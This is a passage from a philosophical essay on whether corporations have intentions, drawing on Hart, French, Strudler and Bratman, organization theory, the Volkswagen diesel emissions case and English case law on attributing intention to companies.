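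The insurer is a harder case for Strudler's choice between management and the whole workforce. Its present managers have never heard of the rule about house numbers, so saying that the firm refuses unnumbered houses does not restate what they intend. In the version with the annual review, the firm keeps finding ways to avoid houses that its managers have never thought about. If that is an intention at all, it can't be described just by describing what the managers intend.

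## Hart's rule of recognition and whether an organization's rules need acceptance

The home insurer's clerks kept returning every application without a house number long after the company stopped inspecting houses. On H. L. A. Hart's account, whether they were following a rule or merely had a habit depends on how they regarded what they did. French took the idea of a recognition rule from Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), but none of the six premises of French's argument mentions the attitude that Hart calls acceptance. Strudler thinks that French has no corporate agent without some such connection between the rules and the people they cover.

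### Habits and rules

A group has a habit if most of its members do the same thing, such as going to the cinema on Saturday nights. They need not notice that the others do it or mind if someone stays at home. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of the book, Hart contrasts such habits with the rule that men take off their hats in church. People criticize a man who keeps his hat on, and they, and usually he, think that keeping it on is a good reason for the criticism. At least some of them also treat baring the head as a standard for the whole group. Hart calls this the internal aspect of a rule. It needn't involve any feeling of compulsion. Chess players may feel no pressure when they move the queen, but each has views about how everyone should move it.

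If a new clerk at the insurer passed an application without a house number and her colleagues told her she had made a mistake, the office would have a rule. If they shrugged, it would probably have only a habit.

Hart uses this distinction to explain how an office can outlast the person who holds it. He imagines a king, Rex, whose subjects habitually obey him. When Rex dies, nobody yet has a habit of obeying his son, Rex II. But if the subjects accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds, Rex II can make law at once, and his first order is law even if he dies right after giving it. Similarly, a new finance director's signature commits her company on her first morning, before anyone there has followed her instructions. An organization chart shows positions rather than the people who hold them, so French needs rules of this kind and not just habits of deferring to particular people.

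In his chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart describes an observer who watches a traffic light and notes that cars tend to stop when it turns red. To him the light is a sign that they will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. If he records only how the drivers behave, he misses that they treat the light as a reason to stop. Some members of a group also see its rules from outside. A man who stops at red lights only when he can see a policeman follows the rule without accepting it.

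### Rules about rules

Hart uses the term "primary rules" for rules that tell people what they must or must not do. He imagines a small society with only primary rules. Its members could not settle doubts about what the rules were, could not change them deliberately, and would argue endlessly about whether somebody had broken one. Secondary rules, which are rules about primary rules, solve these problems. A rule of change gives some person or body the power to make and repeal rules, a rule of adjudication gives someone the power to decide whether anyone has broken them, and a rule of recognition settles which rules the society has.

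French borrows the phrase "conclusive affirmative indication" from Hart's account of the rule of recognition. Hart writes that such a rule specifies some feature, and that when a suggested rule has this feature, people take that as a conclusive affirmative indication that it is a rule of the group, which the group will support by social pressure. The feature may be as simple as appearing in a list carved on a public monument. French applies the phrase to decisions and acts instead of rules, and for him the indication also shows that someone decided or acted for the company's reasons.

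In chapter six, "The Foundations of a Legal System", Hart asks why a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council might be valid. The council had power to make it under a minister's order, the minister had power to make the order under a statute, and the statute is law because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Questions about validity stop at that rule. Hart compares it to the metre bar in Paris, because people checked other measures against the bar but could not check the bar itself for accuracy. The rule exists only because courts, officials and others use it to identify the law.

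In Hart's account, only officials need to accept the rule of recognition. They must treat it as a common standard and criticize one another for departing from it. If each judge followed it only for his own part, without caring whether the others did, there would no longer be a single legal system. Ordinary citizens need only obey the law, even if from fear or inertia, and many of them don't know what makes a statute valid. Hart admits that a society in which only officials accept the rules might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he thinks it would still have a legal system.

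### French's rules and Hart's

Hart's rule of recognition identifies general rules, whereas French's procedural test identifies single decisions, such as the vote to join the uranium cartel. The procedural test looks more like one of Hart's rules of change, because it gives X, Y and Z the power to commit Gulf by voting. French's policy test has more in common with a rule of recognition, since he identifies a company's policies from its documents and past decisions. Hart notes that legal systems usually rank their criteria, as English law ranks statute above precedent. French would need a ranking too, for cases where a company's annual report states a policy that conflicts with its past decisions.

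A company's rules also differ from Hart's rule of recognition in what they need to exist. Hart says that an ordinary legal rule can exist, in the sense of being valid, even if people generally disregard it, but that a rule of recognition exists only as a practice. A company's procedures usually get their legal validity from its articles of association, and the articles get theirs from a statute. So a rule that two directors must sign every loan can be legally valid even if everyone at the company has for years treated the founder's approval as enough. A rule that everyone ignores can't help explain what the company does, so if French wants rules that do, he should require at least the people who make and pass on decisions to accept the company's procedures.

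Officials may disagree about the rule of recognition itself. Hart's example is the constitutional dispute in South Africa in the 1950s. The legislature passed measures that the courts held were beyond its powers, and then created a special court to hear appeals from those judgments. The special court reversed them, and the ordinary courts declared its judgments void. Hart says the two sides could have gone on like this without end if the government had not given up. Nobody could have said what the rule of recognition was on that one issue, though most legal business would have carried on as before.

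Suppose two branches of the family that owns a firm each claim that their own meeting is the board, and one meeting votes to sell the warehouse while the other votes to keep it. The firm still pays its staff and fills its orders, but it has decided neither to sell the warehouse nor to keep it. Unlike a state, it can ask an outside court to settle the matter. If a judge rules eighteen months later that the first meeting was the real board, its vote was valid all along. It doesn't follow that the firm intended to sell during those months, especially if the warehouse manager was putting in new shelves on the other meeting's instructions. Hart similarly argues that if a British statute declared Tsarist law to be still in force in Russia, English courts would have to apply the statute, but it would not change which legal system Russia had.

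French and Hart have fairly similar views on written rules. Hart says that officials seldom state the rule of recognition but show by their actions that they are using it, much as players seldom recite the rule for scoring a goal. He considers writing down a society's rules an important step, but the crucial one is that people acknowledge the text as the proper way to settle doubts. French's structure can also include unwritten customs, but his evidence is usually documents. On Hart's account, a document is evidence of a rule of recognition only if people in the company turn to it when they are unsure.

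### Valid but not intended

Hart's rule of recognition is a test of validity, and a decision or rule can be valid without anyone having intended its content. If Gulf's executives mixed up two resolutions and adopted the wrong one, their vote would still be valid. A council's by-law would also be valid if a typist's mistake made it ban dogs from the wrong park. This is a problem for French if he thinks that satisfying a recognition rule can show what a company intended. It doesn't affect Hart, who was explaining what makes a rule law.

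French's borrowing from Hart goes wrong with the word "conclusive." Enactment can be conclusive proof that a rule is law because officials treat it as conclusive, and a rule is law simply by passing the tests they accept. But agreement among officials can't make it true that Gulf's profit policy helped cause the vote on the cartel. In a note on the sources of law, Hart separates the influences that caused a rule, such as Roman law or popular morality, from the criterion that makes it valid. A rule of recognition supplies only that criterion, so it can't establish the causal link French needs between the policy and the vote.

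French can reply that he relied on Davidson for his account of intention and on Hart only to identify whose decision a vote is. If so, he should have used Hart's phrase only for the procedural test, because the policy test requires an explanation, and evidence for an explanation is rarely conclusive.

Hart's account of acceptance would have helped French more than the phrase he borrowed from Hart. If people at Gulf accept the profit policy as a standard, they send back reports that ignore it and object to proposals that would lose money. The policy then affects what the company does because people treat it as a reason, rather than through a typing error or an attack of nerves. Acceptance also explains much of the difference between the working lender's debt limit and the same limit in the museum's manual. But acceptance is an attitude held by individuals, so a reductionist will say that the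 company's supposed intention now depends on their attitudes.

### Strudler's sham organization and tree trimmer

Strudler objects that French's decision structure has no "normative force", meaning that nothing in it binds the people it lists into a single agent. He imagines drawing up a chart for an organization that consists of himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, who don't know one another. He gives it policies that leave him free to commit a crime, then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. His act fits the chart and the policies, but the chart is a sham, and the three of them have not vandalized anything together.

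This is a good objection to the view that a document is enough. On Hart's theory, the chart fails because neither Johnson nor the reader treats it as settling anything. French can therefore exclude the sham by requiring that people accept a structure's rules. He gives up nothing important by adding this requirement, but he then has to say which people must accept the rules.

Strudler's next case concerns whose acts count as the company's. Strudler quotes French's 1996 claim that when a corporation's employee carries out its policy and follows its procedures, we can properly describe the act as an intentional act of the corporation. Gustav trims trees for Volkswagen as an employee. Volkswagen then dismisses him and hires the firm he sets up, and he goes on trimming the same trees under the same direction. If employment is what counts, the trimming was Volkswagen's act before the change but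 not after it, which seems arbitrary. Strudler allows that French might avoid this result by calling employment one sufficient condition among others, so that a contractor's work could count too.

The case is a problem for French's account of corporate action, but much less of one for his account of intention. A woman who dismisses her gardener and hires a gardening firm intends throughout to have her hedge cut. If Volkswagen intends anything about its trees, it intends to have them trimmed, both before and after it dismisses Gustav. That intention depends on how Volkswagen decided to look after its grounds, and Gustav had no part in that decision in either case.

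### The pirate ship

Strudler uses his story of the three pirates, who turn their ship south while enslaved oarsmen scrub the deck, to criticize French, Pettit and Bratman. He argues that these philosophers have no principled reason to exclude the oarsmen from the group that turns the ship, or to exclude the prisoners in the brig, the corpse on board, the parrots and the rats. He doesn't suppose that any of the philosophers would include the oarsmen. In his view, a person belongs to a group agent only if her will is suitably connected with the group's goals or plans.

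Suppose the pirates draw up a chart with themselves at the top and forty oarsmen below. The chart doesn't make the oarsmen part of the group that decided to go south, and French can explain why if he adopts Hart's idea of acceptance. Hart distinguishes being obliged from having an obligation. Someone who hands his money to a gunman was obliged to do so, but had no obligation to. The oarsmen likewise obey because the pirates will hurt them if they don't, and none of them would criticize another for rowing badly on the ground that the pirates had a right to his labour.

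Volkswagen's workers aren't in quite the same position. An electrician who takes orders about wiring may well think a colleague wrong to ignore such orders, and so accept some of the company's rules in Hart's sense. That doesn't mean she accepts any particular decision management makes about engines, and Strudler is right that she hasn't promised to. But accepting that the board decides which engines to build is different from endorsing its choice. An employee of an arms manufacturer can march against its exports and still insist that only the export director may sign the licences.

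The pirates also show that a structure can work even when most people under it reject it. If the three pirates accept a rule that the majority sets the course, their vote settles where the ship is going, and they will correct the helmsman if he drifts west. Strudler accepts that the pirates are a collective agent but denies that everyone on board belongs to it. French could agree that not everyone belongs and still hold that the pirates' rules helped give their group an intention.

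### Bratman's institutions

In his theory of institutions, Bratman specifies whose acceptance an organization needs. He builds up from small groups to organizations in *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions* (2021) and develops the theory further in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* explains, he starts with cases such as two people painting a house. Each intends that *they* paint it, and so intends the other's share of the work as well as his own. An army or a large company can't work like this, because most of its members have never met, and others can replace them.

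Bratman turns to Hart's social rules and uses his own planning theory to say what accepting one involves. Roth (2023), reviewing Bratman's 2022 book, explains that for Bratman people who accept a rule have a policy of conforming to it. When they criticize one another for breaking it, they are pointing out a conflict with a policy they each have. They need no moral reason to follow the rule, which may belong to a thoroughly wicked institution.

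Only the core group that Bratman calls the kernel has to share such a policy. People in the penumbra, like the insurer's clerk, may conform only to be paid. Some of the rules the kernel accepts are procedural rules, which determine how the organization settles a question and who has authority to settle it. An organized institution is a web of these rules that fit together. In a drug company, for example, one procedure settles which drugs to make, and that decision fixes what another procedure has to settle about which drugs to advertise.

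These procedures can produce an intention of the institution. Bratman imagines a medical charity whose procedures settle that it will send supplies to a certain country. Like a person's intention, this decision leads people to find the means and rules out conflicting plans. According to Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, Bratman holds that some participants may neither intend the outcome nor even know what it is. The charity can intend to send boxes abroad even if a packer thinks they are going to a local hospital. The kernel has to share a policy about how the charity decides, but nobody has to share the resulting intention.

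The charity may not have a reason for sending the supplies, either. Some of its people want to relieve suffering, some want to keep a promise to donors, and others think the law requires it. Bratman says the charity itself need not adopt any one of these reasons. This departs sharply from Davidson and French, who both explain acting intentionally as acting for a reason. Roth doubts that a state that works like an intention is one when so few other mental states accompany it. Bratman answers that the members' own attitudes provide the background, and that an institution's intentions are a distinct kind.

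Brown objects that we often need to know an institution's reasons. Bratman allows that a procedure can settle on an aim as well as an action, so a charity might decide to send supplies *in order to* relieve suffering. Brown replies that a stated aim may not be the real one. An oil company might formally resolve to cut back its work in a river delta to protect birds, when it really wants to attract environmentally minded investors. It may even make sure the birds benefit, because the investors will check. The example also counts against French, if he takes the aims in a company's annual report at face value. The staff may all accept that a resolution is the company's decision and still disagree about why the company passed it, or not know.

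### Who has to accept the rules

Strudler's reply to Bratman is about the penumbra. Gustav the contractor also acts for reasons that Volkswagen's managers give him, since he has to clear his visits with security and send his bills to a finance clerk. Bratman needs a way to count the man who installs seats as a member, but not Gustav. He proposes that members cooperate at least minimally with the organization's rules, and that dealing with one another puts them under pressure to acknowledge its authority. Strudler finds no such difference. The seat installer may ask the personnel office about his benefits or report a spill on the factory floor, but he no more cooperates with the company's rules by doing so than a prisoner cooperates with prison policy by asking when he will be released.

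Strudler thinks most workers in large companies are alienated in this way. They do their jobs for the money, and nobody consults them or tells them about important decisions. A marketing manager is different because she negotiates budgets, enforces the rules among her staff and has some say in what the rules are. Managers like her may form a group agent, or several, such as one in accounting and another in research. The German system of co-determination is meant to give workers a voice in running companies such as Volkswagen, but Strudler doubts that it gives them much of one. He adds that a few truly democratic companies would not change his view of the rest.

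He wants to know whether the corporation can deserve blame beyond what its management deserves, so he requires a connection between the wills of ordinary employees and what their leaders do. Hart requires acceptance only from officials, because they are the people who have to agree on what the law is. Bratman requires it only from the kernel, because on his view a rule of procedure consists partly in the policy that the kernel shares.

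The narrower requirement seems enough for intention. A seat installer's indifference doesn't prevent Volkswagen from having a settled plan to change its tyre supplier, as long as the buyers, lawyers and directors accept the procedure that produced the plan and act on it. Strudler could answer that the plan then belongs to those people and not to Volkswagen, but the buyers might all prefer the old supplier and switch only because they accept a rule that the lowest bid wins. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such a view. Strudler counts Bratman among those who reduce a group to its members, while *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023) argues that Bratman's theory can plausibly be read as holism about what exists, built out of individualistic parts.

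Roth asks why Bratman needs the kernel's shared policy at all, since so many people in an institution conform for other reasons. If every manager in a firm privately despised the rules and enforced them only because he thought the others would report him otherwise, nobody there would accept the rules in Hart's sense. Yet the managers would correct mistakes, carry out decisions and drop conflicting plans just as people who accepted the rules would, so a functionalist would have little reason to deny that the firm has intentions. The difference would show in new situations. A manager who accepts a rule against bribery will ask whether it covers a supplier's offer of a job for his son, while a frightened one will ask only whether anybody is likely to find out. Such a firm could therefore have intentions, but probably only about matters in which each manager expected the others to be watching.

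## Organization charts and how decisions are really made

French looks for a company's decision structure mainly in documents, but the people these documents name are sometimes not the ones who really decide. For example, a furniture maker's credit committee might have the official power to open accounts for new shops. In practice, the sales director phones a clerk, who opens the account, and the committee approves it a month later without discussion. If the sales director gets an account opened for a nearly bankrupt shop, it is unclear whether the furniture maker has decided to give the shop credit or only the sales director has.

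John Danley objected that French's structure does not reflect how companies actually make decisions. It seems French must mean either the official structure or whatever really goes on. The official structure would misdescribe who decides at the furniture maker. According to *Corporate Moral Agency*, Danley thought the actual one would no longer be a normative criterion for telling which acts are the company's. It would include the sales director's phone calls, but also a bribe to the clerk and the chairman's habit of agreeing with whoever spoke last. Every act that influenced a decision would then count as the company's, and French could no longer separate Gulf's joining the cartel from X's taking a bribe.

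Danley added that if the official structure, including the corporate charter, defined a company's acts, a company could never act illegally, presumably because no charter authorizes crimes. The planning theory helps when a board plans something its own policy forbids, but not when the planners have no official power to decide.

Danley compared a company to a machine that a few people control for their own benefit, and he wanted to draw attention to its designers and operators. He could therefore accept that nothing distinguishes certain acts as the company's own, but French can't.

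### What researchers have found inside organizations

In *Seeing the elephant*, Metzger and Dalton use organization theory to address Danley's question about charts. They review other people's research and offer no new data. They challenge the assumption that a company decides as a single rational person would, by choosing a goal and then the best means to it, and they describe two other models for comparison.

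In the bureaucratic politics model, a decision results from bargaining between groups with different interests. Someone's place on the chart may not reflect their power, because expertise, charm or control of information can matter more. The furniture maker's finance department might want to close a factory that its production department wants to keep, and they might settle on closing half of it, which neither wanted. The managers who lost the argument may then change the result when they carry it out.

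In the organizational process model, departments respond to each problem by looking for a standard procedure that seems to fit, from a limited set. If a furniture company's complaints office has procedures for broken legs and late deliveries but none for poisonous varnish, its staff may file a letter about a child made sick by the varnish as a complaint about an unsatisfactory finish.

Metzger and Dalton conclude that companies intend less of what they do than people suppose, and that most corporate wrongdoing is negligent or reckless. They argue that even a senior executive's clear order to break the law may express his own division's aims rather than the company's, unless it is consistent with specific board policies. They mention the fraud at the car-repair centres of the American retailer Sears, where a new pay scheme encouraged staff to overcharge customers, although nobody suggested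 that the managers who introduced it wanted this to happen. They still think companies can be moral agents, because human beings also have conflicting preferences, deceive themselves and fail to act on their decisions.

Bargaining is weaker evidence against corporate intentions than they imply. A coalition government may pass a budget that none of its parties would have chosen, and still intend to carry it out. If both departments at the furniture maker plan around half a factory, the compromise is working as a plan. If the losers keep trying to reopen the question and nobody stops them, the company has recorded a vote but hardly has a plan. How often each happens seems to vary with the company. According to Metzger and Dalton, small firms and large ones in competitive markets are the most likely to decide like a rational person, while large, old firms tend to rely on procedures.

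Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) give a more radical picture in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. They studied what they called organized anarchies, organizations whose preferences are unclear, whose members don't understand how they work, and in which different people take part in different decisions. Universities were their main example, though they thought every organization is partly like this some of the time. They compared an occasion for a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they happen to have.

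Cohen and his colleagues turned this idea into a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers. New choices and problems arrive over the first ten of twenty periods. In each period, the program assigns each decision maker and each problem to the choice closest to completion among those open to it. Each problem adds to the energy its choice requires, and the organization makes the choice once the decision makers have applied that much energy to it. Cohen and his colleagues varied the energy that problems required, how energy was spread among the decision makers, and the rules about which decision makers and problems could go to which choices. This gave 81 kinds of organization, and they ran each with four orders of arrival, for a total of 324 runs.

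The program could complete a choice by resolution, oversight or flight. In resolution, people work on the problems attached to the choice until they have solved them. In oversight, they make the choice quickly, before any problem becomes attached to it. In flight, the problems move to another choice, which makes the original one easy to settle. For example, a university committee might fail to appoint a dean for a year because its members argue about parking at every meeting. Once a committee on buildings opens, they could take the argument there, and the first committee could quickly appoint a dean.

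On average, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40 per cent of choices resolved a problem. The share depended on how hard the problems were and on which choices they could reach:

| Energy each problem required | Any problem can go to any choice | Access by rank | Each problem can go to one choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38% | 61% | 65% |
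| Medium | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| High | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. Among choices that arrived early in the runs with a hierarchy, the organizations made 86 per cent of the important ones by oversight or flight, compared with 54 per cent of the unimportant ones.

These figures follow from the model's assumptions and do not measure how often real committees behave this way. When researchers rebuilt the program decades later, they found that it did not separate the three styles of decision correctly and sometimes completed a choice that had no decision maker. Another reconstruction, however, confirmed that most decisions solved no problem. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020) remark in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* that people often invoke the model but rarely study it.

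If real organizations work like this, the model is more of a problem for French's policy test than for his procedural test. The committee had the authority to appoint the dean, but there may be no university policy that explains why it chose her. Cohen and his colleagues say that an organized anarchy discovers its preferences through action more than it acts on preferences it already has. On French's view, the university would then have made the appointment without intending it. Bratman can say that the university intended the appointment but had no reason of its own for it, which seems closer to the truth.

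In every run of the model, people took part only in choices for which they were eligible, and problems could be attached only to choices the rules allowed. Limiting each problem to a single choice raised the overall share of choices that resolved a problem from 26 to 58 per cent. Official rules about who deals with what can therefore make a large difference even in an organization without consistent goals, so the model is not evidence that organizations ignore their charts.

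In a theoretical paper of 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a reason why organization charts differ from practice. They argued that organizations often adopt official structures because outsiders expect them to, and then keep those structures loosely connected to the daily work. A hospital might set up an ethics committee to satisfy an inspector and never send it a case. The committee's rules would be good evidence that the hospital intends to satisfy the inspector, but poor evidence of how it treats its patients.

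For his book *Moral Mazes* (1988), Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies about how they got on at work. He found that a manager depended on both his official boss and a patron, who might be several levels higher up. Superiors avoided giving detailed instructions and left the details to their subordinates, but received the credit for any success. Metzger and Dalton quote a corporate officer who told Jackall that what is right in a company is "what the guy above you wants from you."

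This reverses the order French describes, in which junior staff prepare a decision and senior people ratify it. A vice-president who tells his staff to cut costs by a tenth and doesn't ask how has not ratified any particular way of doing it. But Jackall's managers knew whose wishes counted, and doing what the boss wants is itself a rule about authority, if a crude one. Interviews at a few companies can't show how common this is, and managers may sound more cynical in interviews than they are in meetings.

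### The Volkswagen diesel case

In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes connected with its diesel cars and agreed on a statement of facts with the U.S. Department of Justice. On Volkswagen's organization chart, a Management Board ran the company and a Supervisory Board oversaw that board. The people listed in the statement as Supervisors A to F were senior employees below both boards.

Volkswagen was officially committed to clean cars. Each time it applied to sell a model in the United States, a representative signed a declaration that, to the best of the company's knowledge, the emission controls would not create an unreasonable risk to public health. After the settlement, a spokeswoman quoted in The Local said the misconduct "went against all of the values Volkswagen holds so dear."

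In 2006 the supervisors in charge of a new diesel engine realized that it could not both meet the American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Engineers working under them designed software that recognized the official laboratory test and reduced emissions during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. In May one engineer warned his colleagues that a function borrowed from Audi existed purely to beat the test and that they could not use it as it was. Others took their objections to Supervisor B, the head of engine development. At a meeting in November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. His successor gave the same answer after a contentious meeting in October 2007.

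By 2012 parts were failing in cars on the road, and the engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode for too long. They explained this to Supervisor A, who by then headed the department, and to a supervisor in quality management. Both told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. In April 2013 Supervisor A authorized an improved version of the software, which detected a laboratory test partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. In August 2015 he and others approved a script for concealing the software at an upcoming meeting with California's regulators. An employee at that meeting disobeyed instructions and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory. The software was in about 585,000 cars.

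The chart and the official policies alone can support either conclusion about whether Volkswagen intended to cheat. The head of engine development was presumably the right person to approve engine software, so his decision plausibly passes the procedural test. The company's declarations to regulators suggest that cheating was against its policy. But selling diesel cars in America was also an important strategic goal, and the software served it. The 1979 policy test gives no way to choose between these policies.

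Counting everything that had an effect as the company's act is no better. Both the deception and the disclosure of August 2015 would then be Volkswagen's acts, because the employee who made the disclosure was also doing his job and changed what happened. Volkswagen would have intended both to keep the secret at that meeting and to reveal it.

Looking for the operative structure, meaning the roles and rules that really governed these decisions, is more useful. The engineers who objected took the question to their department head, and the project went ahead on his decision. When others doubted the new version in 2013, they also asked their superiors to decide. The plan survived three changes of department head. When the software damaged the cars, the engineers improved it. This is strong evidence of a settled plan to deceive the regulators, and on this reading the employee who spoke up in California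 departed from it.

It is harder to say whether the plan was Volkswagen's or only its engine developers'. The rest of the company built, advertised and sold the cars based on what the engine developers had decided. Most of these people presumably thought the cars were clean, but their mistake need not matter, just as the packer's mistake did not matter at Bratman's charity.

The Management Board matters more, because it could have overruled the department. According to Fox Business' *Volkswagen Faces Up to Penalties*, a prosecutor told the court that the conspiracy had reached the "highest levels of the corporation". That claim goes beyond what the statement of facts establishes about the supervisors. If the board knew and let the plan continue, there is little reason to deny that the plan was Volkswagen's. If the supervisors hid it from the board because the board would have stopped it,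 it is more natural to attribute the plan to them and their department.

The guilty plea doesn't settle this. In the statement, Volkswagen accepts that American law makes it responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, which could be true of a company with no intentions. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said there was "a level of knowledge and intent in this company" that set it apart from other car makers, as The Washington Times (2017) reported, but she may have meant the intent of its employees. The decision to plead guilty is a much easier case, because Volkswagen made it the way French thinks companies decide things. The company's lawyers took the agreement to both boards, the Management Board authorized it, the Supervisory Board consented, and the general counsel signed.

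### Telling a rule from an intrigue

French can partly answer Danley. As Metzger and Dalton paraphrase French, the decision structure combines people's acts into a corporate decision only when it is in place and working properly. So he needn't say that the furniture maker's credit committee decides who gets an account. But if this is his whole answer, he has to treat the furniture maker like Pfeiffer's company in anarchy and say that it intends nothing about credit, even though it opens accounts every week in an orderly way.

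An unofficial practice can itself be a rule if the people who make and pass on decisions accept it in Hart's sense. Suppose a clerk thinks the sales director's word is enough to open an account, tells a new colleague so, and would refuse the same request from the warehouse manager. The office then has a rule about who may open accounts. The sales director can even break it, for example by opening an account for his wife's shop when everyone understands that he should leave such cases to the finance director.

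This seems to answer Danley's objection. An accurate description of how people decide includes the standards they hold one another to, so a structure can match the way people really decide and still serve as a standard, which Danley assumed was impossible. A bribe to the clerk also affects which accounts he opens, but nobody, including the clerk, thinks that bribing him authorizes an account. The bribe influences the structure's results without being part of the structure. Some cases will be borderline, since a bribe that everybody pays and expects can turn into a fee.

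People also show that they regard something as a departure by correcting it, apologizing for it or asking for an exception. Hiding it from the organization is also a sign, as when X hides his bribe from Gulf. Volkswagen's engineers hid the software from regulators but discussed it with their superiors, so their secrecy doesn't show that they thought they were breaking the department's rules.

At the furniture maker, the first question is whether other people treat the sales director's decision as final. If the warehouse sends out sofas the same afternoon, they probably do. The committee's record of approving every account proves very little, because it would look the same whether the committee had lost its power or the sales director was good at guessing what it would accept. A case where they disagreed would help far more. If the committee once rejected an account and deliveries stopped,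 it still had the final say, but if the managing director told it not to interfere, the unofficial practice had replaced the official one.

A change of personnel also provides evidence. If the clerk takes the same calls from the next sales director, the power belongs to the post, as it did with Rex II. If she starts sending applications to the committee instead, the old director had personal influence and the company had no rule. What people say about the practice also helps, especially when they are training a newcomer or explaining a mistake. Remarks made before a dispute are usually better evidence than later ones, when people have reasons to shift the blame. For example, the engineer's email of May 2006 is a better guide to how Volkswagen worked than its spokeswoman's statement in 2017.

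The same evidence can show whether a new official rule has taken hold. Volkswagen reported that it introduced or revised nearly 300 internal regulations and policies while an independent monitor, Larry Thompson, was overseeing it after its guilty plea. In August 2018, Thompson found that the company had only just begun to take the steps needed to prevent future scandals, according to the *Thompson Report* (2018) from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys. The number of new rules doesn't show which had become part of the operative structure. Better evidence would be a case in which an engineer cited a new rule against his department head and the head gave way.

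## How courts attribute intention through structures, policies and systems

When a company is charged with an offence that requires intention or knowledge, the court has to decide what counts as the company intending or knowing something. American federal courts largely avoid this question by holding companies responsible for what employees do in the course of their jobs, a rule Volkswagen accepted in its guilty plea. English criminal law does not generally attribute an employee's state of mind to the employer, so judges in England and in countries that inherited English law have had to say which parts of a company's structure show what the company itself intends or knows.

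### The officer whose mind is the company's

The leading English case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), arose from a poster at Tesco's shop in Northwich that advertised Radiant washing powder at a shilling below the normal price. The shop had run out of the special packs, so an assistant put out ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement wrote "all special offers O.K." in his daily record but hadn't checked the shelf. A pensioner who had to pay the full price complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

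Tesco had a defence if the offence was another person's fault and Tesco itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed its appeal because Clement's carelessness was not Tesco's. Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind and must act through living people. When one of its controlling officers acts, he acts *as* the company, and "his mind is the mind of the company." These officers are normally the directors, perhaps a few other senior people, and anyone the board has given full discretion over part of the management. Clement managed about 60 staff, but three layers of management separated him from the board.

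Lord Diplock relied more on documents. He thought one could discover who exercises a company's powers only from its constitution and the directors' actions under it. Nobody had produced Tesco's articles of association in court, so he inferred from Clement's position that Clement was too junior to exercise those powers.

Unlike French, both judges used the organizational chart to identify whose mind to examine, and they treated that person's intention as the company's. If Gulf's board had left the decision about the cartel to X alone, and X had joined only to earn his bribe, a judge applying Lord Reid's test would look for Gulf's intention in X's mind and could ignore Gulf's profit policy. The company whose six managers each approved part of a deceptive advertisement would have no intention to deceive, because none of the managers intended to deceive.

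The magistrates' finding that Tesco had been careful fits French's approach better. They based it on Tesco's training courses, price lists, operating manual and weekly inspections, not on evidence about any particular director. Lord Diplock regarded carelessness as a state of mind, so the magistrates in effect settled a question about Tesco's state of mind by examining its procedures.

Six weeks after the judgment, a member of parliament complained that nobody had expected a large firm to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The test does seem to favour large companies, because the person at fault in a small company is more likely to be a director.

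British law now also has a wider test. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that since 26 December 2023 a company has been liable for economic crimes committed by its senior managers. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, replaced that provision with one that covers every offence. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organization commits it too, with an exception for some conduct entirely outside the United Kingdom. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how to manage them.

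According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), whether a person qualifies depends on their actual influence, not their title or formal reporting lines. The test is therefore based on how the company's structure works in practice, whereas Lord Diplock relied on the company's constitution. The furniture maker's sales director might well qualify, even though a committee has the official power to open accounts. Clement probably still wouldn't, since he ran one of several hundred shops.

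A conviction under section 250 is weak evidence that the organization intended anything. In a commentary on Mondaq, a law firm notes that prosecutors need not show that the organization authorized the conduct or even knew about it, and that they can still use the older doctrine. Osborne Clarke adds that a company can be liable for an offence even when it is the victim. If a finance director defrauds her own company, hardly anyone would say the company intended the fraud.

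### Rules that depend on the statute

In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), Koo, the chief investment officer of a Hong Kong investment company, and another employee used funds the company managed to help take over a New Zealand company. The purchase briefly made Meridian a substantial shareholder, and New Zealand law required substantial shareholders to give notice once they knew of their position. Meridian gave no notice because its managing director and board knew nothing about the purchase. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from New Zealand, held that Meridian knew of its position because Koo did.

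Lord Hoffmann, who gave the judgment, described three layers of rules for attributing acts and states of mind to a company. As Leow explains in *Attribution and Agency*, the primary rules come from the company's constitution and from company law. One such rule treats a majority vote of the shareholders to appoint directors as the company's decision. The general rules are those of agency, which also apply to individuals who act through others. If these two layers would defeat the purpose of a statute meant to apply to companies, the court must devise a special rule by asking whose act or knowledge the statute was meant to count as the company's. For the New Zealand statute, that was the person who had acquired the shares with the company's authority. If only the board's knowledge had counted, a company could have avoided giving notice by keeping the acquisition from its board.

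The primary rules serve much the same purpose as French's procedural test, because they make a vote at a meeting count as a company's decision. French's account has no equivalent of the special rules, which a judge makes to suit a particular statute, perhaps years after the event. Nobody at the company need have accepted or even heard of them. In Hart's terms, the judges are the officials whose acceptance matters.

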